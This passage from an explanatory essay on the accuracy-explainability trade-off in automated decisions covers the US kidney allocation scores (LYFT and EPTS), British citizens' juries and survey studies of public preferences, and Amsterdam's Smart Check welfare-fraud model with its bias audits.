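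The FICO contest suggests that lenders would often lose little accuracy by choosing a readable model, at least when they use conventional credit records. The choice is harder with data such as app logins, where a black box may find more useful patterns and help lenders approve people with little credit history. A borrower whom a scorecard would have refused might reasonably prefer an approval from a model that nobody can explain. But the legal duty to give reasons mostly concerns applicants who are refused, and they don't benefit from the model's accuracy if they were refused because of a mistake they cannot find.

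A lender or regulator could test some post-hoc reasons by changing the factor named in a refusal in the applicant's favour, running the model again and checking whether the predicted risk falls as expected. This would catch some false reasons, but not a misleading choice among true ones. Rudin's weaker proposal would make a lender first show that a readable model would have been less accurate. Neither the American notice rule nor the European right to an explanation requires this.

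## How the United States chose a simpler score for allocating kidneys

The people who rewrote the American rules for allocating donated kidneys considered a score with 17 inputs but, after eleven years of work, settled on one with four. They published an estimate of how much less accurate the simpler score was.

In July 2012, 92,696 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney, and only about 11,000 a year received one from a deceased donor. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which patients get offers, and a non-profit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), runs the system. For years the order depended mostly on how long each patient had been on the list. OPTN's 2012 *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* explains that the early rules favoured close tissue matches, but waiting time gradually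 took their place as better anti-rejection drugs made matching less important.

A queue is easy to understand, but it ignores how long a kidney is likely to last or a patient is likely to live. Some patients died while their new kidneys still worked well, and some young patients had to rejoin the list because their new kidneys soon failed. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that average lifespan after a transplant had fallen by 18 months since 1995, partly because of the queue and partly because patients were getting older.

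### Life Years from Transplant

OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) asked the public to comment on a measure called Life Years from Transplant, or LYFT:

LYFT = expected survival with this kidney − expected survival on dialysis

Each year on dialysis counted as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on it. In one example, a 55-year-old with diabetes could expect to live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 without, a gain of 3.6 years.

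The 17 inputs included the patient's age, body mass index and blood albumin, the donor's age and cause of death, and how well their tissues matched. A computer would have recalculated the score for every patient each time a kidney became available.

At a public forum in Dallas in 2007, the OPTN's kidney committee had presented a version that ranked patients for most kidneys by LYFT alone. It produced more extra years of life than any other system the committee simulated, but older patients got far fewer transplants. Patients also wanted a way to move up the list over time, and some people warned that those with low scores might lose hope and stop dialysis. The 2008 version therefore added time on dialysis:

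score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis + up to 4 points for patients who are hard to match

D runs from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst. This example uses invented patients, neither of them hard to match, and keeps LYFT the same for both kidneys to make the arithmetic simpler:

| Patient | LYFT | Years on dialysis | Score for a good kidney (D = 0.2) | Score for a poor kidney (D = 0.9) |
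|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 15 | 2 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Aged 60 | 4 | 8 | 5.4 | 7.7 |

The younger patient ranks first for the good kidney, and the older patient ranks first for the poor one. With thousands of patients, the order could change a lot from one kidney to the next.

Nobody could check an individual LYFT score against what happened, because each patient either received a transplant or did not. Researchers could check predictions of survival after a transplant, using the c-statistic, the AUC's counterpart for survival times. These predictions were only moderately accurate, and the committee found that even a model with every available factor reached only about 0.71. A perfect score of 1 is unrealistic because two people with the same risk can die years apart. *Equitable Discrimination in Survival Prediction* (2025) proposes a maximum below 1 for judging models of this type.

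LYFT favoured younger patients. In simulations of the 2008 version, the share of transplants going to people aged 18–34 rose from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the share going to people aged 50 and over fell from 50% to 38%. African American patients' share rose from 32.5% to 37.7%, which was one of the committee's main reasons for choosing this version.

### From LYFT to the rules of 2014

The committee held another forum in St. Louis in January 2009. Participants found the plan too complex and suggested matching patients to donors of a similar age. The committee had already rejected a purely age-based rule. That rule was simple to explain, but it ignored illnesses such as diabetes and gave older patients fewer chances because donors tend to be younger.

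In February 2011, the committee proposed age matching again, in a new form. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival. For the other 80% of kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would come first.

The plan caused alarm, some of it based on rumour. MDedge's *The Perfect Match* corrected a false claim that nobody over 60 would get a kidney. Hippen, Thistlethwaite and Ross (2011), in *Risk, Prognosis, and Unintended Consequences in Kidney Allocation*, made the more careful objection that the proposed changes relied on unvalidated models and might unfairly reduce some patients' chances. In August 2011 the committee heard that age matching might violate the Age Discrimination Act. After consulting legal experts, it dropped the idea because people might see it as age discrimination, but did not concede that it was illegal.

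The 2012 proposal kept the rule for the best 20% of kidneys and returned to waiting time as the main factor for the rest. OPTN (2013) announced the adopted policy in July 2013, and it took effect in December 2014 (Smith, Schnitzler and colleagues, 2016, *Cost Implications of New National Allocation Policy for Deceased Donor Kidneys*).

### How the four-factor score works

The new patient score is called Estimated Post-Transplant Survival, or EPTS. For someone without diabetes, the raw score is the sum of:

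- 0.047 for each year of age above 25;
- 0.398 for an earlier organ transplant;
- 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1), or 0.130 if the patient has not started dialysis.

Diabetes adds 1.262 to the raw score and reduces the effect of the other factors. Lower scores are better. The OPTN converts the raw score to a percentage that ranks the patient against everyone on the list. Patients at 20% or below get priority for the best fifth of kidneys.

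OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2024) includes these two patients:

| Factor | Patient aged 52, no diabetes | Patient aged 22, with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.310 | 0 |
| Earlier transplant | 0 | 0.161 |
| Dialysis | 0.130 (not started) | 0.446 (6.9 years) |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 |
| **Raw score** | **1.440** | **1.869** |
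| **EPTS** | **18%** | **32%** |

Suppose both joined the list as adults in the same area and match the donor equally well. The 52-year-old has one point for a year of waiting, and the 22-year-old has 6.9 points for time on dialysis. If one of the best kidneys becomes available, the 52-year-old ranks higher, because everyone in the top 20% comes before the rest regardless of points. For any other kidney, EPTS does not count, and the 22-year-old leads by 5.9 points.

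If the 52-year-old developed diabetes, the raw score would rise to about 1.94 and the patient would lose priority. Anyone can work this out with a calculator, so a patient can check whether a wrong entry matters, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with a COMPAS form. This check is useful because the system treats a patient with a missing or unverified fact as outside the top 20%.

Anyone can also find an oddity in the formula. It adds 0.130 to the score of a patient without diabetes who has not started dialysis. When the patient starts, that amount is removed, so the score improves and then takes about six months to return to its old level.

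### What the simpler score gave up

The committee estimated the c-statistic of the four-factor score at 0.693, against about 0.71 for the model with every available factor. The 2024 guide gives 0.69 and 0.72, though the second figure comes from a different set of transplants. The simpler score therefore misranks about two or three more of every hundred pairs of patients. These errors matter less for kidneys than they would for livers, because EPTS only divides patients into two groups, while the liver system ranks them individually by a score with a c-statistic of 0.867.

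This gap doesn't measure what the country gave up by abandoning LYFT, because the committee also changed the aim. EPTS predicts survival after a transplant and doesn't account for how long the patient would live without one. In 2008 the committee had rejected a system based on survival after transplant alone, partly because it gave no extra priority to people who do badly on dialysis, such as many with type 1 diabetes.

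The simulations give a rough idea of how much benefit was lost in total. Under the 2008 LYFT plan, a year's transplants would have added 51,589 years of life over dialysis, 3,402 more than the 48,187 under the existing system. The 2012 proposal reported a gain of 8,380 years, but that figure counts all the years people live after a transplant, including those they would have lived without one. Multiplying the proposal's figures for years gained over dialysis by the number of recipients gives an increase of about 2,100, or roughly 60% of the gain under the LYFT plan. The two simulations used different data, so the comparison is only approximate. Much of the difference is probably because the 2012 proposal applied its score to only a fifth of kidneys.

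UNOS (2013) presented the board with a simulation of the new plan in which the share of transplants going to people aged 50 and over fell from 59% to 53%. That was about half the drop expected under LYFT.

### How much explainability mattered

Simplicity was part of the reason for the choice, according to the records. The 2024 guide states that the committee asked for only four factors "for the sake of simplicity and transparency". The 2012 proposal also reports complaints that LYFT had too many variables.

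The most specific complaint about complexity in the 2012 proposal came from transplant programmes and concerned logistics. Hospitals have to keep patients' medical tests up to date so that they are ready for surgery, and many do this only for people likely to get a kidney soon. If the order of the waiting list changed with every kidney, hospitals could not tell whose tests to renew. They needed a predictable order, which would have helped them even if the formula were secret, and explaining the formula to patients would not have solved their problem if the order kept changing.

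LYFT was also open to inspection, since the committee published LYFT's inputs and methods. Both scores came from the same family of statistical models, so the choice was between a long formula and a short one. The committee chose its four factors partly because they were objective, clinically relevant and already in the national database.

Fairness to older patients had at least as much influence as ease of explanation. It helped defeat the 2007 version, and the threat of an age-discrimination claim ended age matching in 2011. Age matching was easier to explain than LYFT or EPTS, so it would probably have won if ease of explanation had been decisive. The committee limited EPTS to a fifth of kidneys partly to avoid substantially reducing any group's access.

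Age still counts heavily in the final score. The committee distinguished between using age as a hard boundary and using it as one predictor among several, and some people in their early to mid-fifties do qualify for priority. But a 70-year-old with no diabetes or earlier transplant still has a raw score of at least 2.1, which is worse than the 22-year-old's 1.869, so nobody aged 70 could reach the top 20% on the guide's conversion table. After the committee had dropped the 15-year rule, Eidelson (2013) still examined longevity matching as a question of age-discrimination law.

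### Who took part, and what it cost

David Robinson, a technology policy researcher, describes the overhaul in *Voices in the Code* (2022). He uses it to assess public participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing as ways to govern high-stakes software, and finds promise and limits in them. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an earlier article about his research, calls public input and transparency key to the result.

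The OPTN's documents contain examples of each of these. The committee held public hearings and two forums, asked for written comments on several drafts, ran more than 50 simulations and planned regular reviews after the launch. Public comments changed the policy, most clearly when dialysis returned to the score because patients wanted their priority to increase over time.

Professionals still had most of the seats. The 2012 proposal's acknowledgments list about 110 committee members, most of them physicians. The groups it lists at the St. Louis forum are four professional societies and three others, the American Association of Kidney Patients, the National Kidney Foundation and the Renal Support Network. Dialysis patients whose doctors had never told them about transplants were probably the least likely to take part. The policy helped them anyway, by counting the years they had spent on dialysis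 before joining the list.

The process took from 2003 to the end of 2014, and the old queue stayed in place until then. The waiting list grew from almost 79,000 people in 2008 to more than 92,000 in 2012. If the simulations were right, each year of delay meant the loss of about 2,100 years of life, although a rushed policy might have ended up in court.

### Results and changes since 2014

Records of transplants from 2012 to 2022 show that EPTS separates broad groups of recipients by how long they survive. This supports using it to pick out a top fifth, but does not establish that the new rules lengthened lives. The committee had warned in 2012 that before-and-after comparisons would be hard to interpret because the supply of donors and the quality of care would also change.

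Researchers still use LYFT to judge kidney allocation. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025), in *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, evaluate it by the years of life it adds. But the estimates behind LYFT need updating. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* reports that people aged 55 and over made up 33% of candidates in 1999 and 55% in 2021. A system that ranked everyone by LYFT would have had to account for that change.

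The biggest change to the rules since 2014 was to allocate kidneys according to distance from the donor instead of by fixed donation areas and regions. Castro (2019) set out the plan to drop those boundaries in *Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy*, and the OPTN adopted it in December 2019. The OPTN later responded to critics who had complained to the federal government (OPTN, 2021). In *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, Okada (2026) warns that wider sharing can leave areas with many donors worse off, even when it reduces waste overall.

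The April 2024 guide still used the four-factor formula. The OPTN has been working on a new approach that would rate patients on several attributes and combine the ratings into one score, so the old complaints about complexity could return. Its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* traces this work to a 2021 concept paper. The government is also reorganising the network, and HRSA (2026), the federal agency in charge, lists better data and stronger accountability among its aims. UNOS was still running the allocation system in January 2026, according to *UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* (2026).

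A readable formula can also depend on a disputed measurement. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start earning waiting time when their kidney function falls below a set level. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* describes a proposed class action alleging that UNOS encouraged hospitals to use a flawed race-based adjustment when measuring kidney function, and that this made Black patients wait longer. UNOS replied that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function.

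## What citizens chose when asked to trade accuracy for explanation

American kidney patients could comment on the allocation rules, but professionals held most of the seats on the committee that wrote them. In Britain, the organisers of two citizens' juries asked members of the public directly to choose between accuracy and explainability. A citizens' jury is a cross-section of the population that meets for several days to hear evidence and answer a policy question.

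The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned the juries with a patient-safety research centre in Manchester and later drew on them in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The juries met in Coventry on February 18–22, 2019 and in Manchester from February 25 to March 1, according to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped run them.

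### The question and the votes

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants, aiming to match the population of England in characteristics such as age and education, and in comfort with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for the five days.

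The jurors first heard from four experts. One argued for putting accuracy first, another argued for putting explanations first, and the other two covered the trade-off and the law (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Project explAIn*, 2019). They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders the police should offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

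For each use, the citizens chose between three hypothetical systems. With system A, a person could always trace the reasoning from start to finish. With system B, people would know which inputs mattered but not how. System C gave no explanation.

| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
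| B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| C: 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |

Outside healthcare, most jurors wanted some explanation, but full explanation never won a majority. Even in criminal justice, 21 of the 36 jurors gave up at least part of it for better accuracy. In the recruitment scenario, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems.

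The jurors also voted on how much an explanation mattered to the person affected. For kidney matching, 13 considered it at least fairly important. Only three jurors voted against system C, so at least ten of those 13 chose it even though it gave no explanation.

### The jurors' reasons

For strokes, jurors cared most about a fast, correct diagnosis and noted that doctors do not normally explain how they reached one. For kidney transplants, a juror compared a matched patient to a lottery winner, who does not need to know the order in which the balls came out. That comparison suits a patient who gets a kidney better than one who is passed over. Jurors who preferred system B hoped that a partial explanation would help patients improve their chances.

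Jurors valued explanations in recruitment mainly as feedback to help applicants do better next time. They also doubted that there was always one best person for a job, and thought extra accuracy would help recruitment companies more than applicants. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to work on and to be able to discuss the decision with the police. Many doubted that software could make such a complicated judgement without a human.

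Several jurors wanted explanations to help detect bias or, as one put it, "to prove there is no bias". But others thought the unexplained system might be fairer because it would remove the prejudices of individual police officers.

These reasons suggest that the jurors considered who benefits from accuracy and whether people can act on an explanation, not just whether the decision was medical. A stroke patient benefits directly from an accurate diagnosis and can do little to change the test results behind it. A job applicant can act on feedback but may gain nothing from the employer having a more accurate shortlist. Jurors might have wanted more explanation for a slower medical decision that depended on things patients could change.

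The jurors also used human decisions as a standard. HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, the Manchester researchers' project page, reports that most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions where people would not usually explain theirs. According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, only one juror wanted explanations from AI in those settings, and none wanted them everywhere. One weakness of this standard is that a doctor who doesn't usually explain a diagnosis can still do so if a patient asks, whereas System C could not.

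### The slider experiments

Thirty-six people are too few to represent the public, even if they discuss a question carefully. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven online studies with 2,475 people in total. Four used samples that matched the American or British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

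In the first study, 170 Americans each read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable, even if it was accurate. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole cases, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photos. Ratings were about the same whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. Representative samples of Americans and Britons later gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across all the uses.

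The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI allocated in five applications: distributing vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. In the vaccine example, the flu could be mild or deadly and the vaccine plentiful or scarce. The 84 participants rated explainability 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high and 0.49 points higher when the resource was scarce.

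So far, participants had not had to give up anything for an explanation. In the next experiment, 112 people set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and they favoured it more when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. This is compatible with the earlier ratings, because high stakes can make people care more about both explanations and mistakes, and the slider measured only which concern grew more.

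A larger study of 1,344 Americans found a similar overall preference for accuracy. This time each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and the effects of both became extremely small. People apparently responded to stakes and scarcity mainly when they could compare different combinations.

The overall preference for accuracy was modest too. Calculated from the published statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the slider's midpoint, so a large minority of answers probably favoured explainability. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have exaggerated the preference by mentioning "mistakes" when they defined accuracy. The slider experiments left out parole, which had received the highest ratings for explainability, so they do not contradict the jurors' votes on criminal justice.

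### Context and wording

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) presented the same three accuracy levels that the juries had considered to 468 people online, most of them in the United Kingdom. Participants took the role of someone choosing a system for an organisation. Each considered one of four tasks: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

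Like the jurors, participants favoured accuracy more in medicine than in the other fields. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high for medicine as for hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as for criminal justice. But their preference for accuracy was much weaker than the jurors'. The published regression implies that about 43% of participants chose the 95% accurate system for the medical task and about 30% for the other tasks, while 86% and 92% of jurors chose it in the two healthcare scenarios.

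This might be because the eye disease was less urgent than a stroke, because the participants were choosing as buyers, or because they spent about seven minutes on the whole study and had no experts to question. Whatever the reason, the juries' figures are a poor estimate of how many people would choose an unexplained medical system in other circumstances.

The experiment also tested the effect of wording. Half the participants read that the systems were 75%, 85% or 95% accurate, and the other half read that they had error rates of 25%, 15% or 5%. The researchers expected the second group to focus on errors and choose more accurate systems, but found no significant difference. However, participants who saw accuracy rates rated the system they had chosen as slightly more competent and trusted it slightly more, by just under 0.2 points on a five-point scale, so a vendor could gain a little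 trust by reporting accuracy rates instead of error rates.

### Evidence from 2026

There seems to be no direct replication of the juries or the slider experiments from 2026. The closest study, by Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, surveyed 150 Americans about three equally accurate systems. One could not explain itself, another gave true explanations of unfamiliar reasoning, and the third gave true explanations and reasoned as a thoughtful person would. A majority preferred the third system in five of 16 areas, including medical allocation and bail. In more detailed questions about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, over half rated truthful explanations as essential or very desirable. This fits the juries' results, since people can want an explanation of a kidney decision and still refuse to give up 20 points of accuracy for it.

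Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, studied different trade-offs, involving fairness, privacy and security. Their 777 American participants also changed their priorities from one setting to another. In three of the four settings, they preferred a human decision-maker to an automated one.

None of the three systems offered to the British jurors left the decision to a person. In a YouGov poll of 2,074 British adults, commissioned by the Royal Society of Arts in April 2018, 60% opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice (RSA, 2019). Some jurors may have voted for A or B in those scenarios because they would have preferred a person to decide.

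### From preferences to policy

The organisers invented the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice, and the size of the gap affects whether explanations can make up for lower accuracy. In 1,000 decisions, system A makes 250 errors and system C makes 50. If nobody can correct C's errors, A's explanations would have to help people correct 200 errors to match C. That is hardly possible for strokes, because treatment cannot wait for an appeal. But if A were 94% accurate, it would make 60 errors, and people would need to correct only ten.

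Real gaps are often small, as in the emergency-department and Swiss unemployment studies. The healthcare votes show that jurors would not give up 10 or 20 points of accuracy for an explanation, but not whether they would give up one. The criminal justice votes are more useful here, since someone who accepts a loss of 20 points would presumably accept a smaller one. (A 95% accurate system is also unrealistic in that setting, considering that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time.)

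Jurors could also take the accuracy figures as certain, which a hospital cannot do. The pneumonia network, for example, did well in tests despite the asthma problem. A readable model helps people find such faults, but this has little value to a juror who already knows that the black box is right 95% of the time. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that they may have overemphasised accuracy and left out information about how robust the systems were. They also accept that some experts consider the trade-off a false dichotomy, and say they used it to find out how much explanations mattered to people.

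The questions may also have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who would get a correct decision. Some industry representatives who discussed the results wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

Jurors probably found it easier to imagine being a patient than a defendant. The healthcare witnesses included someone waiting for a kidney and a Stroke Association support worker, but the other scenarios had recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, and no rejected applicant or offender. Van der Veer and colleagues recognise that this may have affected the comparison. The direction of any effect is hard to judge, because an offender might have stressed the harm of a wrong decision as much as the need for reasons.

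Other methods have given different answers, even within medicine. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts the juries with a dermatology survey in which patients gave explainability more weight than accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). The weights were inferred from choices between systems with several features, and such results depend partly on how much each feature varies. All these choices were also hypothetical. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian study of women's preferences, warns that such answers may not reflect what people want, since patients are unlikely to get this choice in practice.

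Even a reliable measure of public preference would not settle whether a patient has a moral right to an explanation, even if most people would give it up. The 33 votes for system C are a good reason for a health service to consider buying it, but a much weaker reason to refuse an explanation to a patient whom the system wrongly passed over, because she never agreed to go without one.

### Whether experts overestimated the demand

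The juries' choices challenge a common assumption among professionals. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though it did not ask them to give up any accuracy. Physicians may prefer it because they often have to answer for a decision and explain it to the patient. The jurors showed no general demand for explanations. The researchers therefore argue that a law requiring explanations for every AI decision could go against citizens' wishes and interests, and they recommend separate rules for different fields.

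This is a good argument against the claim that the public wants explanations no matter how much they reduce accuracy. It has less force where an explanation reduces accuracy little or not at all. In March 2019, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute discussed the juries' findings with data scientists, executives and lawyers, who generally thought the jurors' demands were modest and achievable. Some of the executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse, and that the real obstacles were more likely money and staff. For those organisations, the relevant question would be how much the public wants them to spend on explanations, which the three systems did not test.

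## Amsterdam's explainable welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam built a system called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that might contain mistakes or fraud. The city used an interpretable model, removed inputs that critics called discriminatory, and tested the model for bias. It still abandoned the project in November 2023, after a pilot on real applicants.

Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of families. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

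Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how the city handled welfare applications before Smart Check. A caseworker read each one and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

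City officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. They predicted that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, because people who receive too much have to repay the excess.

### How Smart Check scored an application

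Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so staff could see how much each input added to an applicant's score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose it over more opaque alternatives. The city's public description of the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, presents the ability to see which data led to a flag as one of the model's benefits. Neither source gives the accuracy of a black-box model on the same records, so they don't show whether Amsterdam gave up any accuracy.

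The model had 15 inputs, which the register groups under home address, housing situation, earlier welfare benefits, assets and income. The inputs included whether the person had applied for or received benefits before, the total value of their assets, and the number of addresses the city had on file for them. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid inputs that can stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes.

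The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training records had this label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56.

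An employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave an opinion, and a third, from another department, decided whether to grant the benefit. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. Because an employee made the decision, the model could not refuse anyone money, but an investigation could delay a payment that the applicant urgently needed.

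### Advisers and objectors

The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. All three approved. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, wanted the city to stop. City employees presented the plan to it in late 2021, and the council gave its formal advice in March 2022. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, summarises three objections:

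- Inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on people's data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would score 970 people who had not committed fraud for every 30 who had. Smart Check also screened for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so the share of applications with problems was somewhat higher than the fraud rate suggests.

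In response, the city removed age and other inputs and used fewer overall. It also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. These changes addressed the first objection better than the other two, because the city still planned to score every applicant. The council stopped taking part. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. She felt that the city was informing councillors instead of asking them to decide.

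Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally and had formerly led the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, also opposed the project. He accepted that officials had followed the usual advice on responsible AI, but questioned whether a government may use records of past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

### Measuring bias in the first model

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged. The results had no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the model's error rates by nationality, which work out as follows for every 1,000 people in each group:

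| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Did not need investigating | 403 | 530 |

The city judged fairness by the "false positive share", the percentage of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. This was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants (177 of 1,000) and 13.7% for Dutch applicants (137 of 1,000), so non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face an unnecessary investigation.

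Two other measures divide the same 177 and 137 mistakes by different totals. Among people who did not need investigating, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch (177 / 403) and 26% of the Dutch (137 / 530), which makes the bias look much worse. Among people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch (177 / 530) and 40% of the Dutch (137 / 346), so on this measure the bias was against the Dutch. When the share of people who need investigating differs between groups, as it did here, a realistic model cannot have equal rates for both groups on every measure.

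City officials chose the false positive share because an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that harm evenly. Even with a readable model, they had to make this moral choice themselves.

The same figures show that the model was not very accurate. It correctly classified 58% of the non-Dutch applicants and 60% of the Dutch applicants. Flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been correct for about 60% of them.

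People with a non-Western nationality were also almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The model had no input for nationality or gender, so these differences must have come through other inputs that vary between the groups. Past caseworkers' judgements may have contributed. When the city tested those caseworkers' decisions in the same way, it found the opposite pattern, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals.

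### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each training record counted. A mistake on a record with a weight of 1.2, for example, counts as 1.2 mistakes during training. Among applications that had needed investigating, the city gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not needed investigating, it did the reverse. It then retrained the model on the weighted records, in which the circumstances of non-Western applicants were less strongly associated with a need for investigation.

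On the old applications, this made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth checking. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as did a gap between parents and people without children. The city had not tested for the second gap, which Lighthouse Reports found later.

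Before the pilot, De Zwart had warned the city that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfairness to migrant women, and that correcting this could still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. The finding about parents supports his point that a correction for one group can harm another. But the city could have tested for the gap affecting parents without using a different kind of model.

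### The 2023 pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. openresearch.amsterdam dates it from April to August 2023, the Algorithm Register from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The Pulitzer Center article gives March as the planned start. According to the same article, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences for the people it flagged.

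The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed from the caseworkers' rate.

A low threshold probably explains the extra investigations. The model was trained on records in which more than half of the applications merited investigation, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many people in a population where problems were much rarer. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

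The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals behind its figures, which makes its less favourable account easier to check. But according to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications.

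The city may have been right to call the bias analysis inconclusive. In an invented example, the pilot covers 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flags 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the relative difference would be the same, but chance would be a much less likely explanation. A longer pilot would have helped settle the question, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months.

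De Zwart advised the city in early November to end the project. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April.

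The caseworkers who took over again could not have met that standard either, since the city's tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the city for going back to them without addressing their bias. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory, but thought this was no reason to add an algorithm. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers and then postponed it several times.

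### What the readable model contributed

The Participation Council had a list of the model's inputs, so it could criticise specific ones, and its criticism led the city to remove age. The city also released several versions of the model, so reporters could make up an applicant and see how the score changed, which was far more than defendants in Wisconsin could do with COMPAS.

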